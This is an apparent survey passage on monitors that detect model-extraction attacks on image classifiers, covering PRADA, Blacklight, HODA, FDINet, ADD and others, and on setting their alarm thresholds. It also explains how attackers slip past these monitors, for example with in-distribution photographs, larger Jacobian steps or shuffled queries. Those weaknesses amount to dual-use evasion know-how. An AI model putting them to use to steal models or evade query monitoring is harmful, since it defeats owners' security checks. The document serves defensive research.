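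Queries made with text-to-image models are even harder to detect, because the pictures are realistic, show the target's own classes, and resemble what an honest client might send. Active learning gives the defender only a weak clue, because each batch depends on the answers to earlier ones but the pictures needn't resemble one another.

| Source of queries | Number of queries in the experiments | What the log shows | Do queries depend on earlier answers? |
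|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian steps | About 100,000 | A few natural images, then batches that double in size, each image a fixed step from an earlier one | Yes, from round to round |
| Unrelated photographs | 100,000 | Varied natural images, many outside the target's classes, with some labels much more common than others | No |
| Active learning | 1,000 to 20,000 | Batches of separate images, with a growing share that are hard to classify | Yes, from batch to batch |
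| Generator trained from scratch | Millions | Noise at first, then unnatural images, with groups of near-duplicates | Yes, throughout |
| Text-to-image model | 1,000 to 200,000 | Realistic pictures of the target's own classes, often in equal numbers | Not unless the attacker adds active learning |
| Guided search with an image model | 2,000 to 100,000 | Clusters of realistic variants that gradually shift in one direction | Yes, from cluster to cluster |

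## Detecting attacks by comparing a client's queries with one another

When an attacker builds each image from an earlier one, a monitor can look for the relationship between them. It needs past queries and a way to measure the distance between two images, but it doesn't need to know how the target classifier works or what data it was trained on. Two such monitors, PRADA and SEAT, are meant to catch attackers who are training a copy of the classifier. Most of the others are meant to catch attackers searching for an adversarial image, although some of these should also detect attempts to recover the classifier's weights.

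### PRADA's distance test

PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, relies on the fact that the distances between pairs of points picked at random inside a box almost follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's images to follow much the same pattern. An attacker who makes synthetic images chooses how far each one lies from the one before it, which should distort the curve.

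For each client, PRADA keeps a list of distances and, for every class, a reference set of earlier images. It handles a new image x as follows:

1. The target classifier labels x. Call the class c.
2. If the reference set for c is empty, x becomes its first member and PRADA waits for the next query.
3. Otherwise, PRADA measures the distance from x to every image in that set and adds the smallest one to the client's list.
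4. If this smallest distance exceeds a limit T, x joins the reference set. PRADA then recalculates T as the mean minus one standard deviation of the smallest distances recorded for the set's members, but never lowers it.
5. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA leaves out any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates a number W from the rest.
6. If W is below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

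The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. Step 4 saves memory by keeping near-copies out of the reference set, but their distances still go on the list.

W comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a bell curve:

W = ( Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σ ( dᵢ − m )².

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, m is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ depend on the expected values of a sorted normal sample of the same size. W is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one. Juuti and colleagues tried three tests of normality and chose this one because it separated honest clients from attackers most clearly.

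The Jacobian method shows why the test works. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes every pixel of a 28-by-28 digit by 0.1. The new image then lies

√(784 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × 28 = 2.8

from its parent, whatever the picture shows. The distance is a little shorter if some pixels were already fully black or white and could not move further. Hundreds of synthetic images therefore add almost the same number to the list, producing a spike where an honest client's distances would form a smooth hump. Real attacks produced spikes at several values. One reason may be that PRADA compares images only within a class, so a synthetic image that gets a different label from its parent is measured against other images.

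PRADA never tests as few as five distances, but five are enough to show how W responds. For distances of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the standard constants give

W = (0.6646 × 4 + 0.2413 × 2)² / 10 = 0.99.

For four distances of 2.8 and one of 8, they give

W = (0.6646 × 5.2 + 0.2413 × 0)² / 21.6 = 0.55.

### What PRADA caught and missed

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA against four copying attacks on their digit and traffic-sign classifiers. The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

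| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian method | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Larger steps towards random classes | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Random colour shifts | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| Line search between random inputs | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |

Most of PRADA's alarms came soon after the attacker switched from the opening queries to synthetic images or a line search. It raised no alarm during the opening queries, which were natural images in the first three attacks (100 digits or 430 traffic signs) and 5,000 random inputs in the line-search attack.

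The attack that PRADA missed used steps 2.5 times as large as the original Jacobian method's. The larger steps put each synthetic image so far from its parent that the distances happened to resemble those between real traffic signs. A threshold of 0.94 caught the attack but also caused many false alarms when an honest client sent successive photographs of the same sign. In a 2019 talk, Juuti and colleagues said that robust detection was still an open problem.

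Even if the alarm comes early, the attacker keeps the answers to the opening queries. On digits, a well-tuned copy trained on the 100 natural images alone already reached 82.9% agreement with the target classifier. On traffic signs, the figure was only 32.0%, so stopping the attack at that point would have prevented more of the damage.

PRADA stores whole images, but only those in the reference sets. Juuti and colleagues estimated that the stored images for an honest client who sent 6,000 queries would take up one or two megabytes for digits and about 30 for traffic signs. Larger images need more storage. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so a reference set of 3,000 would need 450 megabytes for a single client.

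### Encoders that recognise near-copies

An attacker searching for an adversarial image starts from one picture and may send the classifier thousands of slight variants of it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a monitor to detect these similar queries. They trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each image into a code of 256 numbers, with similar-looking images getting similar codes. Distance between pixel values would be an unreliable measure of similarity, because a small shift or rotation changes almost every pixel while leaving the picture looking the same.

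The encoder learned from two kinds of pairs. One consisted of a photograph and an altered version of it, for example rotated, cropped or brightened. The other consisted of two different photographs. Training minimised

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the codes of a matching pair, and e₃ and e₄ those of a non-matching pair. The first term pulls matching codes together. The second pushes the others apart until they are at least m from each other, after which it has no effect.

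For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 closest codes in that client's history and averages their distances from the new code. If the average is below a fixed threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and clears the history.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, using two well-known attacks. NES sends random variants of an image to estimate which changes will bring it closer to the wrong class. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves along the class boundary towards the original picture. NES needed about 325,000 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, while the boundary attack needed about 14,700 and set off 288. Both rates work out to one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest possible for a monitor that needs 50 earlier queries and resets after each alarm.

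A code takes 512 bytes if each number uses 16 bits. Chen and colleagues calculated that a client sending 1,800 queries a minute, Google's limit at the time, would generate 5.5 gigabytes of codes in 100 hours, which would cost the service about 14 cents a month to store. Storing codes instead of pictures also reduces the risk to clients' privacy.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner did not test their monitor against model extraction, leaving that to future work. *SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) took up the problem with its own similarity encoder. According to Zhao and colleagues, SEAT relies on a difference between how similar extraction queries are to one another and how similar honest queries are. The name stands for "similarity encoder by adversarial training" because the encoder also learns from images altered to deceive it. This should make it harder for an attacker to disguise related queries.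 Chen, Carlini and Wagner had suggested the same kind of training to strengthen their own encoder.

### Fingerprints that make the search fast

Comparing every query with a long history of codes takes time, and training a good encoder for large photographs is difficult. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems with hash functions, which turn any input into a number of fixed length. Identical inputs give identical numbers, and even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated number.

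For a CIFAR-10 image, Blacklight works in five steps:

1. Round each of the 3,072 colour values to a multiple of 50, which removes most small changes.
2. Write the values in a single row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time. This produces 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Combine each window with a secret random value and hash it.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
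5. Raise an alarm if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, whichever client sent it.

If an attacker changes one colour value by enough to survive the rounding, at most 20 of the 3,053 windows change, so the attacker replaces an average of only about 0.33 of the fingerprint's 50 hashes. Two images normally raise an alarm only if they share about half their windows, which is rare for separate photographs.

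Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against five attacks that search for adversarial images. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. The first alarm came after an average of two to seven queries for four of the attacks, and 19 to 48 for the boundary attack. Blacklight also flagged at least 95% of the queries in those four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the encoder monitor flagged less than 2% of attack queries, because it had to collect 50 new queries after every alarm.

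A fingerprint of 50 hashes takes 1,600 bytes, so a million queries take 1.6 gigabytes. That is about three times the storage the 256-number codes need, but searching the fingerprints is much faster. With 100,000 stored fingerprints, checking a query took a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grew as the database filled. Comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes.

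### Following how queries descend from one another

Blacklight raises an alarm after a single close match between queries. This makes it fast, but it can also flag an honest client, because two frames of a video can match as closely as two queries in an attack. Attackers can also evade it by keeping each query different enough from the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, therefore looked for attacks in whole families of related queries.

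One monitor links each new query to the most similar earlier one. A link's strength is the share of hashes that the two queries' fingerprints have in common, and the monitor ignores links too weak to show that the images are related. In a typical search, the attacker sends many variants of one image, picks a better starting point and repeats. The links then form a tree that branches at each new starting point. Honest queries mostly remain unlinked or form small, irregular groups.

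Each group gets a score equal to the sum of its links. If 40 attack queries each share 30% of their hashes with their closest predecessor, after the first, their 39 links add up to 11.7. Two nearly identical benign photographs have one link, worth at most 1. The attack therefore scores far higher than the photographs, whereas Blacklight would flag the photographs and miss all 40 attack queries.

To decide whether a score is unusually high, the monitor applies Grubbs's test for outliers, which starts from

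G = (largest score − mean score) / standard deviation.

A small neural network then classifies any suspicious group of more than 15 queries as a likely attack or not, based on the group's shape. The monitor keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to disk.

Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed queries from six kinds of adversarial-image search with honest queries, with attack queries making up 1% of the total. Their monitor flagged 96% of attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight, but it raised its first alarm after about 20 queries, while Blacklight raised its first after five. On frames from YouTube videos, their monitor wrongly flagged 0.23% of queries, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight.

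The comparison with Blacklight depends heavily on how researchers set up the attacks. Li, Shan and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged 94.9% of queries from the boundary attack on ImageNet, but Li, Zhang and colleagues later measured only 3%. The attack in the earlier experiment sought one particular wrong label, while the one in the later experiment accepted any wrong label. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained their neural network on examples of the same six attacks used to test it, so it could perform worse against an unfamiliar attack.

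### Watching the scores change

Lee and colleagues look for a different sign that one query led to the next, a trend in the classifier's scores. The score for the original class tends to shift during a search for an adversarial image, while the scores for frames from a fixed camera should vary without a trend.

Their monitor first collects similar queries into groups, using randomly chosen windows of rounded pixel values. Once a group has 15 queries, the monitor lists their scores for the class that the classifier gave the first one. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, which asks whether scores close together in the sequence are related:

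Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k).

Here n is the number of scores, rₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart, and the sum covers a chosen range of k. The monitor raises an alarm when scores with no pattern over time would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing a Q at least as large as the one observed. The owner can use this test even if clients see only labels, because the classifier calculates scores internally.

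In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested 100 attack sequences and 100 sequences of successive camera stills on each of two classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The new monitor flagged every attack and none of the camera sequences. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it flagged all 100 camera sequences on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet. The new monitor used at most about 25 megabytes of memory in their tests.

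Camera stills are an easy test, however, because the scene changes little. When a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in each picture and the classifier probably becomes steadily more confident. The scores would then show a trend even without an attack. Lee and colleagues did not report a test on such a sequence.

### Which copying attacks leave enough of a trace

Published tests show that PRADA can detect the Jacobian method. For most other combinations of monitor and copying attack, one can only infer from how the two work whether the monitor would detect the attack.

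| Queries | PRADA | Encoder with 50 neighbours | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian steps | Caught, unless the steps happen to look natural | Probably, but late | Probably not on colour photographs |
| Untrained generator, with small test changes to its images | Probably | Probably, once enough variants build up | Probably |
| Clusters of variants from an image model | Uncertain | Possibly | Probably not |
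| Unrelated photographs | No | No | No |
| Random inputs against a linear classifier | No | No | No |

The encoder of Chen and colleagues should give a synthetic image a code close to that of the image it was made from, but their monitor needs 50 close neighbours to detect an attack. The Jacobian method doubles its collection of images every round. If it starts with 100 seeds, each seed and the images derived from it number more than 50 only in the sixth round, after more than 3,200 queries in total, whereas PRADA needed 120 queries.

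Blacklight has a different weakness here. After a Jacobian step of a tenth of the brightness range, the new image's fingerprint would have little in common with the original's, even though a person could see that the images were related. Such a step is about 25 of the 256 levels, so it moves roughly half of a typical photograph's values to a different multiple of 50, and few windows of 20 values would stay unchanged. Li, Shan and colleagues designed Blacklight for the much smaller changes in an adversarial-image search and suggested other defences against attackers who use a copy of the classifier.

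Blacklight should easily match the slightly altered images that an attacker sends while training a generator from scratch. Images from a text-to-image model are harder to match, because the model can generate the same scene again with different values in nearly every pixel. An encoder might still detect the similarity if it was trained on such variations.

Comparing queries fails to detect attacks that use natural photographs, even if the attacker chooses them by active learning, because the photographs need not resemble one another and so produce no spike for PRADA to detect. Pictures from a text-to-image model can be just as varied. Maho and colleagues' public-model search can finish in five queries, long before PRADA has enough distances to run its test.

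PRADA also raised no alarms, at the thresholds used for digits, for clients who sent random pixels. Juuti and colleagues had included these clients among their honest examples, but an attacker could send the same kind of images to solve for the weights of a linear classifier.

### Exact extraction remains untested

None of the papers on PRADA, Blacklight, Query Provenance Analysis or the monitors of Chen, Lee and their colleagues reports a test against exact extraction. The closest is PRADA's test against the line search of Tramèr and colleagues. This attack looks for class boundaries between random inputs, but uses the answers to train a copy. On digits, PRADA raised the alarm 560 queries after the search began, while Juuti and colleagues estimated that the attack would need far more than 500,000 queries to succeed.

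Attacks that recover a model's weights should be easier to notice than most copying attacks. Measuring one critical point of a digit classifier takes 3,135 queries. Blacklight's rounding would turn nearly all of them into the same image, so it should raise an alarm on the second query. The encoder monitor should raise one by the 51st, although an encoder trained on photographs may behave unpredictably on random noise. PRADA would compute a long list of almost equal distances.

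The monitor of Lee and colleagues might not flag a cluster of near-identical queries from an attacker. Their benign examples included 100 sequences for each classifier made by adding random noise to a single picture, and the monitor correctly passed them all. An attacker measuring a neuron in a deeper layer sends very similar queries, made by changing a central input slightly in random directions, and can shuffle them so that the scores show no trend. An owner worried about weight recovery would therefore need a separate alarm for large clusters of near-copies, regardless of how their scores change over time.

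## Detecting attacks by comparing queries with expected data

A second family of monitors compares a client's images with those the classifier was built for. Suppose an attacker sends a traffic-sign classifier 50,000 unrelated photographs of things like kitchens and dogs. A monitor that looks for near-copies would find none, but one that checks for expected content could notice that the photographs don't show traffic signs. Researchers call an image unlike the training data "out of distribution".

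These monitors all depend on the assumption that, on the whole, honest clients' images resemble the training data more than attackers' images do. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this assumption fundamental in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*. It can hold for groups of images even when some honest images resemble the training data less than some attack images do, so most of the monitors wait for several queries before deciding.

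### Comparing a client's images with the training set

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), four of the researchers who designed the ActiveThief attack, presented VarDetect in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*. They built it around a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short code, and the other rebuilds the image from that code. Training also pushes the distribution of the codes towards a bell curve the designer chose.

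The owner needs the training images but no examples of attacks, and prepares the monitor in three steps:

1. Mix each training image with random noise to make a set of artificial outliers.
2. Train the autoencoder on both sets, so that the 32 numbers in each code gather around 0 for training images and around 5 for outliers.
3. Store the codes of the training images.

VarDetect then keeps each client's last 100 queries and measures how far their codes differ from the stored ones. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

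‖ (mean of φ(a)) − (mean of φ(b)) ‖,

where a runs over the client's codes, b runs over the training codes, and φ expands each code into a much longer list of features. Because of this expansion, two sets of codes with the same average but different spreads still give a positive result. If the result exceeds a threshold, VarDetect raises an alarm.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.5, it raised an alarm for random inputs, Jacobian steps and ImageNet photographs on all three classifiers, and none for honest clients. With a threshold of 1.0, it missed the photographs on two of the three. Random inputs were the easiest to detect, so VarDetect should also detect the noise-like queries of exact extraction, although they didn't test that. They reported only whether each kind of client set off an alarm, not detection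 or false alarm rates.

They also measured how accurate an attacker's copy was when a detection threshold of 0.25 stopped the attack. For the house-number classifier, stopping the attack cut the accuracy of a copy trained on photographs from 92.6% to 15.7%. The Jacobian method was less affected. Its copy of the clothing classifier fell from 84.7% to 75.5%, probably because the attack starts from genuine images that resemble legitimate queries.

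### How hard each image is to classify

A classifier in training settles on a label for a clear picture early and keeps changing its label for an unclear one. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, used this to measure how hard an image is, without knowing its true label. The monitor works as follows:

1. While training the classifier, the owner saves snapshots of it, for example 11 snapshots over 100 passes through the training data.
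2. Each query goes through all the snapshots. Its hardness is the number of the first snapshot after which the label no longer changes, from 0 to 10.
3. The monitor counts how many of the client's images have each hardness.
4. After a fixed number of queries, usually 100, it compares these counts with the average for honest clients.

The comparison uses the Pearson distance,

1 − Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y),

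where X and Y are the two lists of shares, Cov is their covariance, and σ is the standard deviation of each. The distance is 0 when the two lists rise and fall together and 2 when they do the opposite.

An invented example with three levels of hardness shows the calculation:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Distance from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shares | 60% | 25% | 15% | |
| First account | 52% | 30% | 18% | 0.01 |
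| Second account | 10% | 35% | 55% | 1.97 |

For the second account, subtract the average share, 33.3, from every entry. The expected shares become 26.7, −8.3 and −18.3, and the account's become −23.3, 1.7 and 21.7. Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives about −1,033. The squares of the first list add up to 1,117 and those of the second to 1,017, so the distance is

1 − (−1,033) / √(1,117 × 1,017) = 1.97.

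One weakness of the Pearson distance is that it compares the pattern of the shares but ignores how large the differences between them are. In the example, an account with shares of 40%, 32% and 28% would also score 0.01, although it has a third fewer easy images than expected and nearly twice as many hard ones. Fewer such accounts would pass with 11 levels instead of three.

Attacks produced very different query patterns from honest use. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest clients and 10,000 attackers for each kind of attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Some attacks used Jacobian steps, and others used natural photographs from two other collections. After 100 queries, the monitor had flagged every attacker and only 0.02% of honest clients. It did equally well against an attacker who sent ImageNet photographs to classifiers for birds and everyday objects whose training had started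 from a public model.

The same researchers tested VarDetect on their CIFAR-10 attacks. With 100 queries, it detected all the Jacobian attackers but only 0.7% of those who sent CIFAR-100 photographs. With 500 queries, it detected 73.8% of the CIFAR-100 group. VarDetect has no rule for setting its threshold, so the researchers used HODA's, which allows almost no false alarms. A looser threshold would have caught more attackers, since VarDetect's measurements at 500 queries separated them from honest clients almost perfectly.

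HODA needs very little memory, because it stores 11 counts per client and no images. Its main overhead is running 11 classifiers on every query. An owner who didn't keep the snapshots would also have to train the classifier again.

The method might catch attackers who look for difficult images, as in active learning or the public-model search of Maho and colleagues, but Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did not test it against either.

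### Distances inside the classifier

The outputs of a classifier's inner layers, called features, contain more information about an image than its label does. A kitchen that the classifier labels "stop sign" may share its colours with real stop signs but produce quite different features in the later layers. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, measure this difference in five steps:

1. For each class, choose the training images that the classifier labels most confidently. These are the anchors, 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other classifiers.
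2. When a query arrives, record its label and its features at five layers.
3. At each layer, measure the distance between the query's features and those of every anchor in the same class. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances.
4. Pass the distances to a small neural network, which classifies the query as honest or malicious.
5. Average these verdicts over 50 or 500 queries, and raise an alarm if the share of malicious ones is too high.

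Yao and colleagues tested six attacks on classifiers for CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces and skin lesions. Using 50 queries, the monitor detected between 80% and 100% of attack windows, depending on the attack and the classifier, and flagged at most 4.1% of honest windows. Attacks that train a generator from scratch were the easiest to detect, at 97% or more. With 500 queries, the monitor raised no false alarms, but detection didn't always improve. The detection rate for active learning on skin lesions fell from 89.9% to 80%.

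The small network in step 4 must be trained on both honest and suspicious images. Yao and colleagues say that the defender doesn't need to know how attackers choose their queries. But for three of the four classifiers in their experiments, the suspicious training examples were different images from the same collections as the attacker's photographs, which helped the defender considerably.

The face classifier is a fairer test because the defender and the attacker used different collections of faces. The monitor detected 83.9% of 50-query windows when the attacker used Knockoff Nets and 97.1% with active learning. With 500-query windows, it detected 93% in both cases. The method therefore doesn't need data from the attacker's own source, although two collections of faces still have a lot in common.

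### Judging each image by itself

In *SAME*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector trained on example outliers performs poorly when real attack queries look different from those outliers. With their method, the owner needs only the training images and the classifier's ordinary outputs, not outliers or a query history.

Their monitor uses a masked autoencoder, a network that sees an image with parts hidden and tries to rebuild the whole. After training on the classifier's own images, it should rebuild similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. This fails for Jacobian steps, which change a genuine image only slightly, so the owner also trains a second classifier to give the target's answers from rebuilt images. On a slightly altered image, the two classifiers tend to disagree. The suspicion score combines both signs:

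S(x) = α ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α) ‖F(x) − F′(x̂)‖².

Here x̂ is the rebuilt image, F is the target, F′ is the second classifier, and α sets how much each sign counts.

Because the monitor checks each query separately, spreading queries over many accounts does not help an attacker. But its results are too unreliable to use alone. To catch 95% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, the monitor would also flag 12.5% of honest queries if the attack images came from a generator, 44.0% if they were CIFAR-100 photographs and 56.7% if they were made with Jacobian steps. On handwritten digits, these rates fell to 0%, 1.3% and 27.4%.

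A monitor that is often wrong about single queries can still identify attackers reliably if its results are combined across many queries from the same account. Suppose it flags 44% of honest queries and 95% of attack queries, and the owner looks at 50 queries from each account. An honest account would have about 22 flagged queries and an attacker about 47, so an alarm set at 35 would almost never be wrong. This calculation assumes that queries are independent, but a real client's images are not. If a client's camera makes one picture look unusual, it probably does the same to all of them.

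### Pooling an account's queries

The account-aware distribution discrepancy, or ADD, pools the features themselves instead of separate verdicts. For each class, the owner calculates the average of the training images' features and a covariance table, which records how the features vary together. The monitor needs no further training and no examples of attacks. It then handles each query like this:

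1. Add the query's features and its label to a window that holds the account's most recent queries.
2. Group the window's images by label, and calculate the average and covariance for each group.
3. Measure how far each group lies from the training images of the same class.
4. Average these distances, counting each class in proportion to its share of the window.
5. Flag the account if the result exceeds a threshold.

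Step 3 uses the squared Fréchet distance,

d = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr[ Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^(1/2) ],

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the training images, μ′ and Σ′ are those of the client's images, and tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. If each image had only one feature, this would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

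Treating each class separately protects honest clients who need only a few classes. A client who sends only ships and trucks has an unusual mixture of classes, but the ship images should still resemble the ship images in the training data. A simpler version that ignored the classes performed badly for such clients.

On CIFAR-10, Mei and colleagues perfectly separated honest windows from windows of CIFAR-100 photographs using only eight queries per window. Detection was much harder when the target was a CIFAR-100 classifier and the attacker sent CIFAR-10 photographs. Even with a window of 256, 11.1% of the attack queries went undetected at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest queries. Storing 64 queries takes 64 kilobytes per account, and the check adds less than five milliseconds to each answer.

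In *D-ADD*, the extended version of this work, Mei and colleagues added a step that moves each image's features towards the averages of the classes it might belong to:

new features = (1 − α) × old features + α × Σ pₖμₖ.

Here pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k, μₖ is that class's average, and α lies between 0 and 1. An image that clearly belongs to one class moves towards that class's average, while the pulls on an unfamiliar image towards different averages should largely cancel out. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the window to 32 and the share of attack queries that got through to 4.8%. It made detection worse for some other clients.

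ADD appears to be the most recent such monitor for image classifiers, but newer work applies the same idea to other systems. *FlowGuard* (2026) protects systems that detect intrusions into energy networks. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares batches of queries sent to a language model with a reference set of legitimate queries.

### The results side by side

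All five monitors have results against an attacker who copies a CIFAR-10 classifier using natural photographs. The VarDetect figures come from the rerun by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues.

| Monitor | Attacker's photographs | Queries per verdict | Attacks detected | Honest windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarDetect | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| VarDetect | CIFAR-100 | 500 | 73.8% | 0.13% |
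| HODA, 5 snapshots | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 93.8% | 0.01% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100% | 0.02% |
| FDINet | CINIC-10 | 50 | 80.3% | 4.1% |
| FDINet | CINIC-10 | 500 | 90% | 0% |
| SAME | CIFAR-100 | 1 | 95% | 44.0% |
| ADD | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 100% | At most 5% |

In the same tests as HODA and VarDetect, PRADA detected 4.4% of these attackers from 500 queries.

Only the HODA and VarDetect rows are directly comparable, because they share a classifier, a set of attacks and a rule for the threshold. FDINet was tested on a harder attack, since CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and some of the same images. SAME and ADD set their thresholds after the scores were known, to catch 95% of attack queries or accept 95% of honest ones. This gave them an advantage over a real owner, who must set the threshold before any attack arrives.

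HODA has the best published figures, and ADD needs the fewest queries to judge a client reliably, but the table can't show which would work better on a real service. In every row, the honest "clients" are random samples of the classifier's own test images, which come from the same collection as its training images, so they match the training data more closely than most real clients would.

### Honest clients with unusual images

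Some of the researchers also simulated honest clients whose images came from a different source. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used STL-10, a photograph collection covering nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. HODA flagged 5.27% of these clients, compared with 0.02% of those who used CIFAR-10's own test images. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 removed almost all of these false alarms and barely affected attack detection, but an owner would need a sample of such clients to know how far to raise it.

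Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on clients who sent images from related classes that the classifier had not been trained on, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect raised an alarm for these clients on two of the three classifiers. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepted all of them and still detected the three main attacks.

Mei and colleagues tested ADD on STL-10 photographs and on handwritten digits from USPS, a smaller and noisier collection than MNIST. The table shows the share of attack queries that the monitor, using a window of 16, accepted when it also accepted 95% of legitimate queries.

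| Honest client's images | ADD | ADD with adjusted features |
|---|---|---|
| USPS, all ten digits | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| USPS, three digits | 14.5% | 5.8% |
| STL-10, nine classes | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| STL-10, three classes | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Judging each image by the classifier's confidence alone missed more than half of the attack queries in all four cases, so pooling helps. But we can't tell from these results how many unusual honest clients ADD would flag, because the measure sets the threshold separately for each group of clients so that exactly 5% of their queries are flagged. An owner who set the threshold using MNIST digits might flag many more of the clients who send USPS digits.

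### Attackers with suitable images

An attacker can remove the difference these monitors measure by using images that closely match the training data. Atli and colleagues found that their own detector, which judged images one at a time, became less effective as the attacker's photographs grew more similar to the target's. They argued that every method that looks for out-of-distribution images has this limit, and pointed out that companies sell unlabelled data from almost any field.

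Later results fit this argument. On CIFAR-10, FDINet had its lowest detection rates on the two attacks that used CINIC-10 photographs, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the overlap between the two datasets. An attacker could realistically choose CINIC-10, since Oliynyk and colleagues used it to make close copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers.

A high detection rate can also be misleading. The attacker in the SAME experiments copied a digit classifier by sending it handwritten digits from EMNIST, another public collection. The monitor could catch 95% of these queries while flagging only 1.3% of honest ones. But an honest client would also send handwritten digits, and they might resemble EMNIST more than MNIST. Similarly, the skin-lesion photographs that FDINet treated as an attack could have come from an honest clinic. Such a monitor detects images from an unfamiliar source, but the owner still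 has to work out whether they are part of an attack.

Researchers have had the same difficulty with language models. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* describes a monitor that can't distinguish between someone copying a model and a customer using ten accounts to benchmark it.

None of the five monitors' papers reports a test with images from a text-to-image model. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a copy on such images, and it matched the target much better on generated images than on real photographs, so the two kinds evidently differ in ways that affect a classifier. FDINet and ADD might detect this difference in the features. HODA might not, if the generated images are mostly clear examples of their class. In the three-level example, an account with 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard images would score less than 0.01.

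*MISLEADER* (2025) proposes a defence that doesn't assume attack queries are out of distribution. The defence changes the model instead of monitoring its clients.

The assumption is most plausible where suitable images are hard to obtain. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) considers attackers who have no images from the target's own field, receive only labels and can make 5,000 queries. They have to send other kinds of images, and 5,000 queries is many more than any of these monitors needs to reach a decision. This kind of monitor is therefore more useful for a medical classifier than for one that recognises cats and lorries, provided the threshold allows for honest hospitals with different equipment.

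## Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor reduces a client's queries to a number, and the owner has to choose the value that triggers an alarm. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest clients. Owners rarely have examples of the attacks they will face, so they usually run the monitor on queries they trust and set the threshold so that few or none of them trigger an alarm.

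### How PRADA got its thresholds

PRADA raises an alarm when W, a measure of how well the distances between a client's images fit a bell curve, falls below the threshold. Juuti and colleagues suggest first running the service with only honest clients, then choosing the highest threshold that causes no alarms.

The researchers simulated 30 honest clients, each sending 6,000 images picked at random from one collection. Fifteen clients queried the digit classifier with MNIST digits, USPS digits or random pixels. The other fifteen queried the traffic-sign classifier with German signs, Belgian signs or random pixels. They split each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted one false alarm for each chunk in which PRADA raised any alarms.

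The highest threshold without false alarms was 0.96 for digits but only 0.87 for traffic signs. Belgian signs and random pixels fitted the bell curve well, but German signs fitted it less closely. The worst case was a separate test that imitated a car approaching 207 road signs and photographing each 30 times. Pictures of the same sign are close together and far from pictures of other signs, so their distances don't form a single hump. With a threshold of 0.90, PRADA raised false alarms in 0.6% of chunks. With 0.94 the rate was 0.1%, but only because the researchers left out the road-sign sequences, which caused many false alarms.

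### What a test without false alarms proves

Juuti and colleagues chose these thresholds using the same clients on whom they then counted false alarms, so they were guaranteed to find none. If the threshold is just below the lowest W among N honest clients, the next client of the same kind has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring even lower. With 15 clients per classifier, that chance is about 6%.

The true false alarm rate could be higher. If a share p of honest clients would cause an alarm, the chance that N independent clients all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty clients without an alarm are therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 10% per client. Each threshold depends on only 15 clients, which raises the limit to about 18%.

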